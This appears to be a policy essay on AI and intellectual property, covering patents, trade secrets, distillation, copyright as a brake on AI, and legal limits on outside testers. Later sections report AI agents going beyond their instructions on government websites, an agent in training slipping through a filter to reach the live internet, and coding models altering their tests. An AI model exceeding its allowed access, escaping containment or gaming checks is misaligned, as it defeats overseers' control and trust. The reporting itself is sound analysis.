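Britain has made patent eligibility easier to establish. Emotional Perception AI applied to patent a system that uses a neural network to recommend music or videos likely to produce a similar emotional response. British law excludes computer programs "as such" from patents. In *Emotional Perception AI Limited v Comptroller General of Patents* (2026), the UK Supreme Court held that a neural network is a computer program, whatever hardware it runs on. It still allowed the company's appeal, because the claimed system needs some physical hardware, which is enough for it to count as an invention. The company has no patent yet, as the patent office must now filter out any features that do not contribute to the system's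 technical character, then decide whether what remains is new and inventive.

These rules reward better models more than new uses for existing ones. A small company that trains a standard model to read dental photographs will struggle to keep rivals from doing the same in the US, but it also faces less risk from other people's patents. Foley & Lardner, a law firm that sells patent advice, argues in *From Abstract to Applied* that refusing patents on such uses has discouraged investment and disclosure in medical AI. But the US had authorised more than 1,000 AI-enabled medical devices by 2025, so any such effect did not stop companies from bringing products to market.

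### Who holds the patents

The World Intellectual Property Organization, the United Nations agency for patents and copyright, counted about 54,000 generative AI inventions in patent filings published from 2014 to 2023. The table shows where the inventors were.

| Country | Generative AI inventions |
|---|---|
| China | 38,210 |
| US | 6,276 |
| South Korea | 4,155 |
| Japan | 3,409 |
| India | 1,350 |

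China had six times as many AI inventions as the US by patent count, but American companies trained more of the notable models. Ping An, a Chinese insurance company, had 1,564 inventions, while Google's parent company Alphabet had 443. Patent counts are therefore a doubtful measure of innovation, although studies such as Peukert's use them as one. They are also a poor guide to how much patents block others from using AI, because a patent applies only in the country that granted it and Chinese applicants file relatively few abroad.

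A single important patent could matter more than thousands of minor ones. Nearly all large language models use a design called the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. Google has held a US patent on a version of it since 2019, but there is no public record of Google suing a competitor over it. One likely reason is that big technology companies own many patents they could use against each other. OpenAI promised in 2024 to use its patents only defensively.

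### Lawsuits, but no withdrawn model

Patent owners without a chatbot have less reason to avoid suing, and several sued AI companies in 2026. In July, the University of Tennessee's research foundation sued Anthropic over two patents on computing inspired by neuroscience, seeking damages and an order to stop the alleged infringement. Reuters' *University of Tennessee sues Anthropic over neural network technology* (2026) describes the case as probably the first patent suit against the company. In November, a Texas company sued Anthropic over patents on attention, the technique a model uses to determine which earlier words matter most (Law360, *Anthropic Accused Of Infringing AI Attention Patents*). Many Worlds 2T Innovations alleges that OpenAI infringes five patents (Quinn, 2026, *OpenAI Sued Over AI Patents Covering Retrieval, Personalization and Content Generation*).

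Makers of AI applications also sue each other. AI.Law, which sells software for drafting legal documents, accuses its rival Eve Legal of copying a patented method, according to Law360's *Eve Legal Accused By AI.Law Of Infringing AI Drafting Tech*. As in the Ross case, a small company must pay for its defence while it is still building its product.

A US court is unlikely to order a leading chatbot off the market over a university's patent. Since the Supreme Court's 2006 eBay decision, a patent owner seeking an injunction has had to show that money would not make up for the harm, which is hard for an owner that sells no competing product. German courts grant injunctions more readily, so a developer would face more risk there.

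A court-ordered royalty would delay an AI developer only slightly. Suppose a developer spends $40 billion a year and a court orders it to pay $200 million a year for one patent. That is 0.5% of its budget, which would put it about two days behind if its computing power grows 2.5-fold a year. Twenty such royalties would take 10% of the budget and put it about 42 days behind.

Hardware is easier to block than software. The US International Trade Commission can ban imports of infringing goods without applying the test from the eBay case. After the commission ruled against Apple in a dispute with the medical technology company Masimo, Apple sold watches in the US without their blood-oxygen feature for about 19 months, until it redesigned the feature in August 2025. Most advanced AI chips are made in Asia, so a similar ban could delay data centres.

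Robert (2026) reports in *Should we expect a wave of AI patent cases?* that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has sued Microsoft twice and Amazon once since May. Its latest suit concerns Adams Bridge, an encryption component of Microsoft's data-centre hardware. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke found that patent disputes over the main type of computer memory rose 119% in US federal courts in 2025, though that could reflect a small number of cases. Lawyers quoted by Robert expect a wave of suits like those that followed the internet boom, Wi-Fi and smartphones. But smartphones spread to most of the world during the seven years Apple and Samsung fought over phone patents, so a wave of suits need not slow a technology much.

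### An inventor must be human

Stephen Thaler, the computer scientist who tried to register copyright in a machine-made picture, also applied for patents on a food container and other inventions that he said his AI system DABUS had made by itself. He named DABUS as the inventor, and most patent offices refused the applications.

| Place | Outcome |
|---|---|
| US | The Federal Circuit ruled in 2022 that inventors must be people; the Supreme Court declined the case in 2023 |
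| UK | The Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Thaler in December 2023 |
| European Patent Office | Its appeal board ruled that an AI cannot be an inventor |
| Japan | Courts ruled against him at every level, ending in March 2026 |
| South Africa | Registered the patent without examining it |

The Japanese courts considered whether Thaler could own DABUS's inventions the way the owner of a tree owns its fruit. They decided he could not, because DABUS is not a physical thing that anyone can own in that sense, according to AIPPI's *AI as an Inventor of Patents?* The final ruling left the question to legislators, and SOFTIC, a Japanese foundation for software law, hopes they will settle it.

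ThePrint reports that supporters of Thaler, including the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, told the US Supreme Court that the rule endangered billions of dollars of investment. That prediction would hold only if companies could not name a person as the inventor instead. But in 2024 Germany's highest civil court accepted an application naming Thaler as the inventor who had prompted DABUS. In other countries too, the refusals concerned applications that named a machine, which most companies do not want to do.

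Under US law, a person named as inventor on a patent must have conceived the invention, which means forming a definite idea of the complete invention in her own mind. USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) repeats a court's explanation that she needs a particular solution, "not just a general goal or research plan". The guidance treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment, and applies the same test whether or not she used it.

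In its previous guidance, from 2024, the patent office treated a person working with AI somewhat like one of two joint inventors and required her to contribute significantly. The new wording could be harder to satisfy, because someone working alone with AI must now have conceived the invention herself. In practice, though, the office presumes applicants have named the right inventors. Rich and Borella (2025) think the law has not changed and that the office is telling examiners to be more willing to grant patents.

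The test gets harder to pass as AI does more of the research. Suppose a chemist asks an AI system for a molecule that blocks a certain protein. If it suggests 50 and she redesigns one to make it safer, she has a good claim to the new molecule. Her claim is weaker if the system designs the molecule and directs a robot to test it, because she contributed only the goal. AI systems can now produce research results with this little human input. If the patent's owner sued a competitor for infringement, the competitor could demand the laboratory's records, including the chemist's prompts, and ask a judge to invalidate the patent because no human invented the molecule.

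### Keeping a chemist involved

Companies therefore have a reason to keep people involved in design work, or at least to record what they do. Morgan Lewis' *USPTO Issues Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, advises companies to document each person's contribution and never name an AI system in an application. Insilico Medicine, which used AI to find both the biological target and the molecule for its lung-disease drug rentosertib, patented the drug with people as inventors. Its chemists still had to make and test dozens of candidate molecules.

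Drug companies can afford this precaution. A new drug in the US typically sells for about 13 years before cheap copies arrive. Without a patent, a company could rely on a separate rule that protects its clinical trial data, but that gives a new chemical drug only about five years. For a drug that earns $500 million a year, the eight lost years would cost $4 billion, far more than the salaries of a few chemists. The human-inventor rule is therefore more likely to change how companies organise research than to stop them using AI.

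Materials companies have no such data protection, but many of them can keep an invention secret. A competitor can buy a new battery and analyse it, but a new catalyst may never leave the factory. If AI-made inventions become hard to patent, companies may put more effort into inventions they can keep secret. Some research will also become free for anyone to use, because published results are no longer new and so can't be patented. In 2023 Google DeepMind published about 380,000 crystal structures that its AI system predicted to be stable.

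### Why developers prefer secrecy

Training methods suit secrecy better than patents. A patent application normally becomes public after 18 months, so rivals can read how the method works. If a rival used the method, the patent owner would struggle to prove it, because training happens on the rival's computers and the model may show no trace of the method. Examiners often take two years or more to grant a patent, by which time the method may be out of date. After Recentive, a US court might also refuse to uphold the patent.

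When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it left the model's size, data, computing power and training method out of the technical report, citing competition and safety. Six years earlier, Google researchers had published the transformer in enough detail for anyone to build one. Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check a model's safety.

The first reasoning models give a rough idea of how much secrecy delays rivals. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which works through a problem at length before answering, but did not explain how it had trained the model. About four months later, on 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model of similar ability, and described its method in a paper. Within days, researchers at Berkeley had reproduced the main effect in a small model for about $30.

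The four months are an upper estimate of how long secrecy delayed DeepSeek, since it would have needed time to train a model even with OpenAI's instructions. Secrecy may also lead several companies to pay for the same failed experiments, and nobody can observe that waste. But a developer that expected rivals to copy each advance within weeks might spend less on finding the next one.

### Engineers who change employers

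Techniques spread when engineers change jobs. In California, where most leading American AI developers are based, employers cannot enforce a contract that bars someone from joining a competitor. An engineer may therefore take general skills and experience to a new job, but the law does not allow them to take confidential files or specific secrets.

Courts can act quickly when they suspect theft. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had taken secrets about its chatbot Grok before moving to OpenAI. A judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI there. xAI then sued OpenAI, but Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first complaint in February 2026 because xAI had not alleged any misconduct by OpenAI. She allowed xAI to file a new complaint. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, of stealing secrets about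 the company's AI supercomputers for the benefit of China.

These cases can hurt the new employer as well as the engineer. Waymo, Google's self-driving sister company, accused Uber in 2017 of benefiting from about 14,000 files that an engineer had downloaded before he left. Uber settled a year later for shares worth about $245 million and sold its self-driving unit in 2020.

Noncompete contracts, which restrict where people can work after leaving a job, probably slow the spread of ideas more than occasional lawsuits do. Michigan began to allow them in 1985, apparently by accident, when it repealed an older law. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming (2009) found that inventors there then changed jobs about 8% less often, relative to inventors in other states that did not enforce such contracts. In Britain, Google DeepMind has reportedly kept some departing staff from joining competitors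 for up to a year while continuing to pay them. An AI engineer's knowledge may be worth much less after a year.

### Training on a rival's answers

A developer can also learn from a rival's model without hiring anyone, through distillation, which means sending the model many questions and training its own model on the answers. In 2023 a Stanford team used 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model to turn a small Meta model into a passable assistant, Alpaca, for less than $600. The team barred commercial use of Alpaca, partly because OpenAI's terms forbid using its answers to develop competing models.

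Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If each answer averaged 1,000 tokens, the collection would have cost about $240,000 at Anthropic's usual price for a mid-range model. At that price, distillation is far cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch.

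The law gives developers only partial protection against this. Copyright may not cover the answers, since US law requires a human author. Contract terms bind the account holder, but not someone who finds the answers posted on a website. Trade secret law generally lets a company study a product it has bought, but fraud can make this unlawful. In 2020 a US appeals court held that using a bot to collect millions of insurance quotes might be theft of a trade secret, even though anyone could look up a single quote. Such a case would be hard to win against a company in Beijing.

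Developers have therefore changed their products. OpenAI shows users a summary of its models' reasoning instead of the full text, partly to keep competitors from training on it, and has required some business customers to verify their identity. These measures make the models slightly less useful to honest customers. They matter little to a firm like the one in Leeds that adapts a model for surveyors, because it can use an open-weight model such as R1, whose licence expressly allows distillation.

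### Set against copyright

Copyright has cost developers more money than patents have. No patent owner is known to have won nearly as much from a developer of general-purpose models as Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books. Copyright disputes also delayed several products by two to twelve weeks, while no patent claim is publicly known to have delayed one. This could change if an import ban covered the chips that developers rely on.

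Secrecy may have delayed rivals more than copyright fees have. DeepSeek took four months to match OpenAI's o1. A developer whose computing power grows 2.5-fold a year would have to spend about 26% of its budget on licences to fall that far behind, and Anthropic's copyright settlement was less than 4% of its yearly spending on computing. But licence fees can slow the leading developer, while secrecy mainly slows those trying to catch up. The law also accounts for only part of the delay from secrecy, because OpenAI could have kept its method to itself even without trade secret statutes.

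## Would slowing AI through these rules make it safer?

Some people who fear advanced AI want copyright lawsuits and licensing rules to slow the technology, so that researchers have longer to learn how to control it. Others who share the fear oppose this approach because they think copyright would hold back the wrong systems and leave bad rules in place for decades.

### Two kinds of harm

AI can harm the people whose work or data went into it. A novelist may lose sales to machine-written books, and a chatbot may repeat someone's medical history. Copyright and privacy law can deal with such harms without slowing AI. Anthropic's settlement paid about $3,100 a book, and Italy's order made OpenAI give people a way to object to its use of their data, but neither visibly delayed the company's next model.

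A different danger is loss of control, in which an AI system does things its developers did not intend and cannot stop. Milder incidents have already happened. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents searching federal websites in the summer of 2026 went beyond their instructions. Some took already public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, and posted it elsewhere on the internet. OpenAI could still stop the agents, but many researchers worry that far more capable systems could do irreversible damage, and some fear human extinction.

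A measure can reduce one of these dangers without reducing the other. For example, a developer that pays every author whose work it trains on may still build a model that can hack into power stations.

### The case for using copyright as a brake

If models become more capable faster than researchers learn to control them, delaying the models narrows the gap. Since 2022, people on AI-risk forums have proposed that donors worried about AI pay for artists' lawsuits. One precedent is the investor Peter Thiel's secret funding of the lawsuit that bankrupted the news site Gawker in 2016. With money for good lawyers and technical experts, artists would have a better chance of winning a ruling that developers must license their training data.

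Supporters like lawsuits because they use existing laws. A new safety law has to pass a legislature, where AI companies can lobby to weaken it, but a company that is sued can only settle or try to win. Plaintiffs also have an easier task than safety campaigners, since they need to show that a developer copied a book, which its own records may confirm, rather than that a future model might escape control.

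Lawsuits also bring allies. Suppose an environmental group wants to stop a coal-fired power station because of its emissions, while people living nearby object that the chimney would spoil their view and that the builder skipped a planning step. The group would be foolish not to help them, even if it doesn't care about the view. Supporters of slowing AI through lawsuits see artists, authors and newspapers as similar allies. Helping them might also win over campaigners against AI's present-day harms, who complain that people worried about extinction ignore artists and workers.

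A ruling that training on copyrighted work requires a licence would apply to every developer that trains models in the country. A company that slows down on its own may lose customers and staff to its rivals, but that risk is smaller when the same rule burdens them all.

### The case against

The best-known reply is Matthew Barnett's late 2022 essay *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites*, which uses "neo-luddites" for people who oppose AI to protect their income. Barnett agrees that a delay could help. But AI progress depends on computing power, data and algorithms, and a rule that restricts only data leaves the other two to advance. Such a rule may affect what kind of AI companies build as much as when it arrives.

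Barnett mainly objects that artists and safety campaigners want different things, so the rules artists want would improve safety only by coincidence. Events since then mostly support him. Universal Music and Warner Music ended lawsuits against AI music companies by agreeing to license their songs. Disney, which had sued Midjourney, agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, though the deal later collapsed. A company that sells licences earns more when developers train more, so it may stop siding with safety campaigners once it is paid. Illustrators who would refuse to license their work at any price are more reliable allies, but they have less money for lawyers.

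Barnett also warns that a bad rule may be hard to replace. Copyright rules do tend to last, and Britain has twice tried and failed to widen its mining exception. But Barnett thinks people who expect very powerful AI within five years may have no better chance to regulate it, so supporting a poor rule would be desperate but sensible for them. Four of those five years have passed. Someone who expects such AI by the end of 2027 could accept most of his reasoning and still fund the lawsuits. But his prediction that people would get chances to regulate AI explicitly for safety has come true, which makes a poor substitute less necessary.

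Barnett also worries about alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. He suggests that if the law allowed training only on out-of-copyright works, a model might resemble a person from more than 95 years ago. Researchers who needed a particular kind of text to make models safer might also be unable to get it. One commenter adds that models learn human values largely by imitating human writing, so training on fewer writers would give them a narrower range of values. Another replies that the most useful data for alignment is probably people's ratings of a model's answers, which are seldom public anyway.

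The worry applies most to a rule that no major jurisdiction has adopted. Openly licensed collections contain plenty of modern writing, and in the Swiss experiments a model trained without opted-out data lost little general knowledge. Developers can also commission ratings without a publisher's permission. Copyright might still slow alignment research by making data harder to get, but it would probably slow work on more capable models at least as much.

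The essay *Copyright & AI* argues that, because the US Constitution allows copyright in order to promote progress, the only question about unlicensed training is whether it helps or hinders science and the arts. On that view, a donor who pays for a copyright lawsuit to slow science down is using the law against its purpose. Artists who bring such a suit could answer that a court rules on their claims, not their donors' motives. The essay also gives a reason to protect newspapers from chatbots that summarise the day's news, which is that newspapers could lose the income that pays for reporting. But that would justify a rule on retrieval, which would do little to slow training.

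### When a limit makes things worse

A limit on AI can be dangerous if it blocks the safe version but allows the unsafe one. A commenter on Barnett's essay models this with three thresholds, each an amount of computing power and data. The figures here are invented to illustrate the model.

| What a developer could build | Resources needed |
|---|---|
| Very powerful AI using better methods, with no safety work | 100 |
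| Very powerful AI using better methods, made safe | 150 |
| Very powerful AI using today's methods and brute force, which the commenter expects to be unsafe | 400 |

A limit of 200 would be ideal, because it rules out brute force but allows the safe version. A limit of 120 would be the worst, since developers could build an unsafe system but not a safe one. A limit of 50 would stop all three and give people more time. But if a government then raised the limit gradually, it would have to pass through the dangerous range between 100 and 150. The commenter only guesses that the thresholds come in this order, and calls the conclusion uncertain.

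Nobody could use copyright to set the limit at 200. Copyright restricts the use of text according to who owns it and whether they agree to sell, so the limit would depend on court rulings and licence prices, and each new ruling could move it. A government could much more easily set a particular limit on computing power.

### How much time it would buy

The time gained so far is small. By the earlier estimate, licences that took a tenth of a leading developer's budget would give safety researchers a one-time gain of about six weeks. Six weeks could be very useful just after someone had found a serious fault in a model, but nobody can time licence fees to cause the delay then.

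Courts are also slow compared with AI. Thomson Reuters sued Ross in 2020, and the appeals court ruled in 2026. Over those six years, computing power growing 2.5-fold a year would grow more than 200-fold. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023. According to the Association of Research Libraries' *ARL Weekly News Roundup* (2026), its case is among the first on AI and copyright to reach summary judgment, when a judge can decide a case without a trial. The losing side can then appeal. Congress could act sooner, and Giella (2026), in *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions*, thinks the Congress starting in January 2027 might be the first to tackle AI and copyright comprehensively.

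A much longer delay would require a court to forbid unlicensed training outright, and a ban that was later lifted could be dangerous. Suppose an appeals court imposed one and the Supreme Court overturned it a year later. A developer that had kept buying chips would then have 2.5 times as much computing power, and could jump to a model it would otherwise have reached in smaller steps. Researchers would not get to study the models in between. Barnett mentions this problem, known as an overhang, though it is not his main objection.

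An outright ban might also slow only the countries that enforced it. Safety campaigners who want a worldwide delay have as much reason to worry about this as officials who want to stay ahead of China.

### Which systems the rules slow

Copyright most restricts AI that competes with creative work, but most of the ways people fear losing control of AI involve other kinds of AI.

| Kind of AI | What copyright has done to it | Main harm at stake |
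|---|---|---|
| Music generators | Udio stopped downloads; Suno agreed to replace its models | Lost income for musicians |
| Video generators | Sora restricted famous characters; Seedance 2.0 reached other countries weeks late | Lost income for studios and artists, and fake videos of real people |
| Chatbots that retrieve news | Publishers have sued, but most services continue | Lost income for newspapers, and false statements about people |
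| Agents that write code and use computers | GitHub's Copilot added a filter against copying public code | Attacks on computer systems, and loss of control |

In November 2022, programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over the coding tool Copilot. By July 2024 a judge had dismissed most of their claims, and they appealed. Even a win for the programmers might not have deprived Copilot of much training data, because developers have plenty of code that was released for reuse.

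Privacy law also restricts data that has little bearing on dangerous abilities. Regulators kept Meta from training on Europeans' posts for eleven months, but a model can learn to break into computers without those posts.

One commenter on Barnett's essay argues that slowing image generators would still help. Companies would earn less from them, leaving less money for riskier projects. Courts could also later apply the same precedents to other kinds of AI. The money argument is weak while chips are scarce. Sora used a lot of computing power, so closing it probably freed some for OpenAI's other models, including agents. Precedents might matter more. A ruling that all unlicensed training is unlawful would affect every model that learns from the web, including those behind coding agents.

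### From human text to trial and error

Restricting the use of human writing as training data could push developers towards reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. Many safety researchers consider this the riskier method. Training on text teaches a model to predict what people write, while reinforcement learning can teach a model to get a high score in ways nobody intended. For example, a coding model may learn to alter the test that checks its program instead of fixing the program.

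OpenAI's decisions suggest the concern is reasonable. In August 2026 the company said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Staff used the time to strengthen and test the training environments and extend monitoring, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. The company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones.

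It is unclear how much copyright adds to the shift. A reply to the forum question *Are lawsuits against AGI companies extending AGI timelines?* argues that lawsuits speed AI up very slightly, because they lead developers to work harder on simulated data. It compares two Google DeepMind programs that play the board game Go. AlphaGo learned from human games and then by playing against itself, while its successor, AlphaZero, learned only by playing against itself and became stronger.

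Go is a favourable example because its rules determine who won, so the lesson applies best to mathematics and code, where answers can often be checked. Developers have a strong reason to use reinforcement learning in those subjects whatever the law says, and most of them begin with a model trained on text, which a severe shortage of text would also weaken. Copyright therefore probably adds a small push in a risky direction, towards reinforcement learning, but nobody has measured the effect.

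### Fewer developers, easier to watch?

EFF, an American digital rights group, argues that broad licensing requirements would strengthen the largest technology companies and shut out small developers. Someone who fears losing control of AI might welcome this. A safety regulator with 30 inspectors could send ten to each of three developers, but only one to each of 30. A few companies can also agree on common limits more easily than many can. OpenAI, Anthropic and other leading developers signed a joint letter called "Pacing the Frontier" in 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

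But a small group of companies doesn't always agree. When OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic said that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause. Neither company stopped developing new models, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A few very large companies may also resist a regulator better than many small ones, and a government may hesitate to punish a supplier it can't replace.

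Copyright would remove few of the companies that a safety regulator most needs to watch. The leading developers can afford licences, and the cost of computing already keeps almost everyone else from training the strongest models. The firms that struggle to pay for licences are more like the one in Leeds that adapts a model for surveyors, and nobody expects that firm to lose control of its model.

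Some of the small organisations that struggle with these rules are trying to make AI easier to examine. The Swiss project Apertus publishes its models and documents its data, so outsiders can study how training shapes behaviour. Creative Commons, which produces a widely used set of free licences, says in *Key Issues* (2026), a submission to the European Commission, that legal uncertainty over data mining hurts public-interest research and AI. It asks the EU to let researchers share their datasets so that others can repeat the work.

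Copyright claims have already damaged one such public resource. In 2023 a Danish anti-piracy group got Books3, a collection of pirated books, taken off the site that hosted it. Books3 was part of the Pile, a public collection of text that the non-profit EleutherAI had used to train its Pythia models, which many researchers use to study how abilities develop during training. The models are still available, but anyone who wants to check them against the original data now has to find a copy of the pirated books. Authors had a legitimate complaint, but the removal hurt open research more than it hurt companies that kept their data secret.

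### Eleven days in September

OpenAI's pause in September 2026 shows how a direct safety measure differs from a copyright rule. On 20 September, an agent in training was practising searches on a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the filter meant to keep it off the live internet and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI stopped that training run and later extended the pause to all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and to any use of them with tools.

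The company said it would resume work only after confirming that the gap was closed and testing the system further. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that work resumed on 1 October with the internet blocked. The run at fault had stopped for 11 days, and other work probably stopped for less. At the growth rate assumed earlier, licences would have to cost a developer with a $40 billion budget about $1.1 billion a year to delay it by 11 days.

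Anthropic's settlement over pirated books, which cost it about two weeks of its spending on computing, makes a useful comparison.

| | Anthropic's settlement | OpenAI's pause |
|---|---|---|
| What prompted it | Pirated copies of books | An agent that reached the live internet |
| How quickly it followed | About a year after the authors sued | The affected run stopped at once |
| Cost | $1.5 billion | Up to 11 days of work on the strongest models |
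| What the company changed | Agreed to destroy its pirated files | Closed the gap and moved training offline |
| Who could force it | A court | Nobody outside the company |

The two events may have slowed progress by similar amounts, but only the pause made an escape less likely. It also stopped the systems that had caused the problem without affecting OpenAI's released products.

OpenAI's pause, in the last row of the table, is the best argument for the lawsuits. The pause was voluntary, so OpenAI could have ended it at any time, and its rivals kept working. President Trump said that month that the US would not be "putting on brakes", according to Condon. A court order binds a company even if it would rather not comply, and a ruling on training would bind its competitors too.

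Italy's privacy regulator acted against ChatGPT ten days after a data leak, without a trial, and lifted its order once OpenAI had made specific changes. It could do so only because personal data was involved. A law could give a safety regulator similar powers to halt a training run over a failed containment test. OpenAI says in *AI policy window* that it will argue for international standards on when development should slow or stop, but someone would have to enforce them.

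Direct safety measures also slow AI more than people may assume. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's new monitoring has a compute overhead of about 20%. A developer that gave up a fifth of its computing power to monitoring would fall about three months behind, twice as far as if it spent a tenth of its budget on licences. For someone who wants AI to go more slowly, monitoring is a better way to do it than licences, because the money pays for people and programs that watch the models.

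### What lawsuits and disclosure laws reveal

Lawsuits can help safety without slowing AI, by forcing companies to hand over documents. The public learned from authors' lawsuits that Anthropic had downloaded pirated books and that Meta had given up on buying licences. No regulator had found this out. Executives who know that a court may read their messages also have a reason to behave better.

So far, however, copyright lawsuits have revealed how companies copied works but little about whether their models are dangerous. Lawyers request documents that help prove copying, and judges usually limit them to those. Records of tests for dangerous abilities, or of employees' warnings about a model, would seldom be relevant to a claim that a company copied a novel.

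Lawsuits can also harm privacy. In May 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, so that the newspapers suing it could search them for copied articles. For several months, people who had deleted a conversation about their health or marriage could not be sure it was gone.

Some laws require companies to disclose information even when no one has sued them. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, makes developers of generative AI publish a summary of their training data. They have to describe its sources and say whether it includes copyrighted works or personal information and whether they used synthetic data. The law exempts systems that only federal agencies use for defence or national security. xAI sued to block the law in December 2025, arguing that it would expose trade secrets.

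Such a summary is of modest use for safety. Someone testing whether a model could help make a biological weapon would want to know which virology papers it was trained on, and whether the test questions were in its training data, since a model can score well on questions it has memorised. A high-level summary includes neither detail. It might show that a developer had moved from human writing to synthetic data, which would help settle the argument about substitution.

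The TRAIN Act, one of the federal bills Giella discusses, would let a copyright owner use a subpoena to find out whether a developer had trained on her work. An author would learn far more from this than from a list of websites, but a safety tester would learn nothing unless she owned the copyright.

The threat of a lawsuit can also make companies disclose less, and may be one reason why Meta stopped naming its training data sources after the first LLaMA model. A law that requires disclosure from every company avoids this problem, because a company can't protect itself by saying less than its rivals.

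### A refused exemption for testers

Copyright law also affects people who test AI from outside. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 US law, forbids bypassing technical locks that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress, on the advice of the U.S. Copyright Office, may exempt particular activities. Security researchers already have an exemption, which they use to look for flaws in voting machines and phones.

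In the round that ended in October 2024, researchers asked for a similar exemption to test the "trustworthiness" of generative AI. They wanted to look for biased, sexually explicit or copyright-infringing answers, and feared that bypassing a service's safeguards, such as account checks, might break the law. According to the Federal Register (2024), the US government's official journal, opponents replied that the exemption was too broad, since it might even cover Blu-ray players, and premature while Congress was still working on AI.

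The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency that advises the president, supported an exemption. It thought section 1201 did not cover most of the testing, but that some prompts might violate the law. It also accepted evidence from academics who said the law had discouraged their work.

The Librarian refused, on the advice of Shira Perlmutter, who then headed the Copyright Office. Perlmutter agreed that the research was important, but she found that the companies' control over their own platforms was holding researchers back and that an exemption from section 1201 would not change that. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes Suzy Wilson, a Copyright Office official, as saying that the refusal was not a comment on the policy behind the research.

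Some testers welcomed the reasoning. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office* explains that the Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for legal protection for security researchers, had asked the Office to confirm that their techniques do not violate section 1201. It concludes that the Office did so. The decision therefore removed some legal risk, although a clear exemption would have protected researchers more firmly than the Office's explanation for refusing one.

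An AI company doesn't need a copyright claim to shut out people who test its system, because its terms of use let it close their accounts. In late 2023 the film artist Reid Southen showed that Midjourney could produce near-copies of film stills, and Midjourney banned him. In 2024 more than 350 researchers and others signed an open letter asking AI companies to promise not to sue or ban people who test their systems in good faith.

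The U.S. Copyright Office has grouped requests for the next round of exemptions into ten classes, and the first comments are due on 7 December 2026 (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). One class covers the existing exemption for repairing medical devices, because opponents objected to its renewal. The Office intends to recommend renewing all the other existing exemptions, so security researchers should keep theirs until October 2030.

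### Secrecy and outside evaluators

Trade secrets probably limit outside testing more than section 1201 does. Evaluators who get inside access usually agree that the developer may remove confidential material from what they publish. When the non-profit evaluator METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report. Some of this is reasonable, since details of how a model works could help a rival or a hacker, but the developer being evaluated also decides what counts as confidential.

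Protection against copying can also hide evidence of unsafe behavior. Outside testers who use OpenAI's public products see only a summary of a model's reasoning, because the company wants to keep rivals from training on the full text. The testers may therefore miss a sign that the model planned to cheat. The full text is imperfect evidence too. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said in August 2026 that a model's reasoning does not always give an accurate picture of its motives, according to The Next Web.

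The incidents on government websites show how little an outsider may be able to establish about what AI agents did. Transluce, an independent AI evaluator, said agents that appeared to come from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack into a Department of Education site. Condon reports that OpenAI had not confirmed this and that the department had found no evidence of any effect on its website. OpenAI's records of its agents' actions could probably settle the matter, but no copyright or privacy law gives an evaluator the right to see them.
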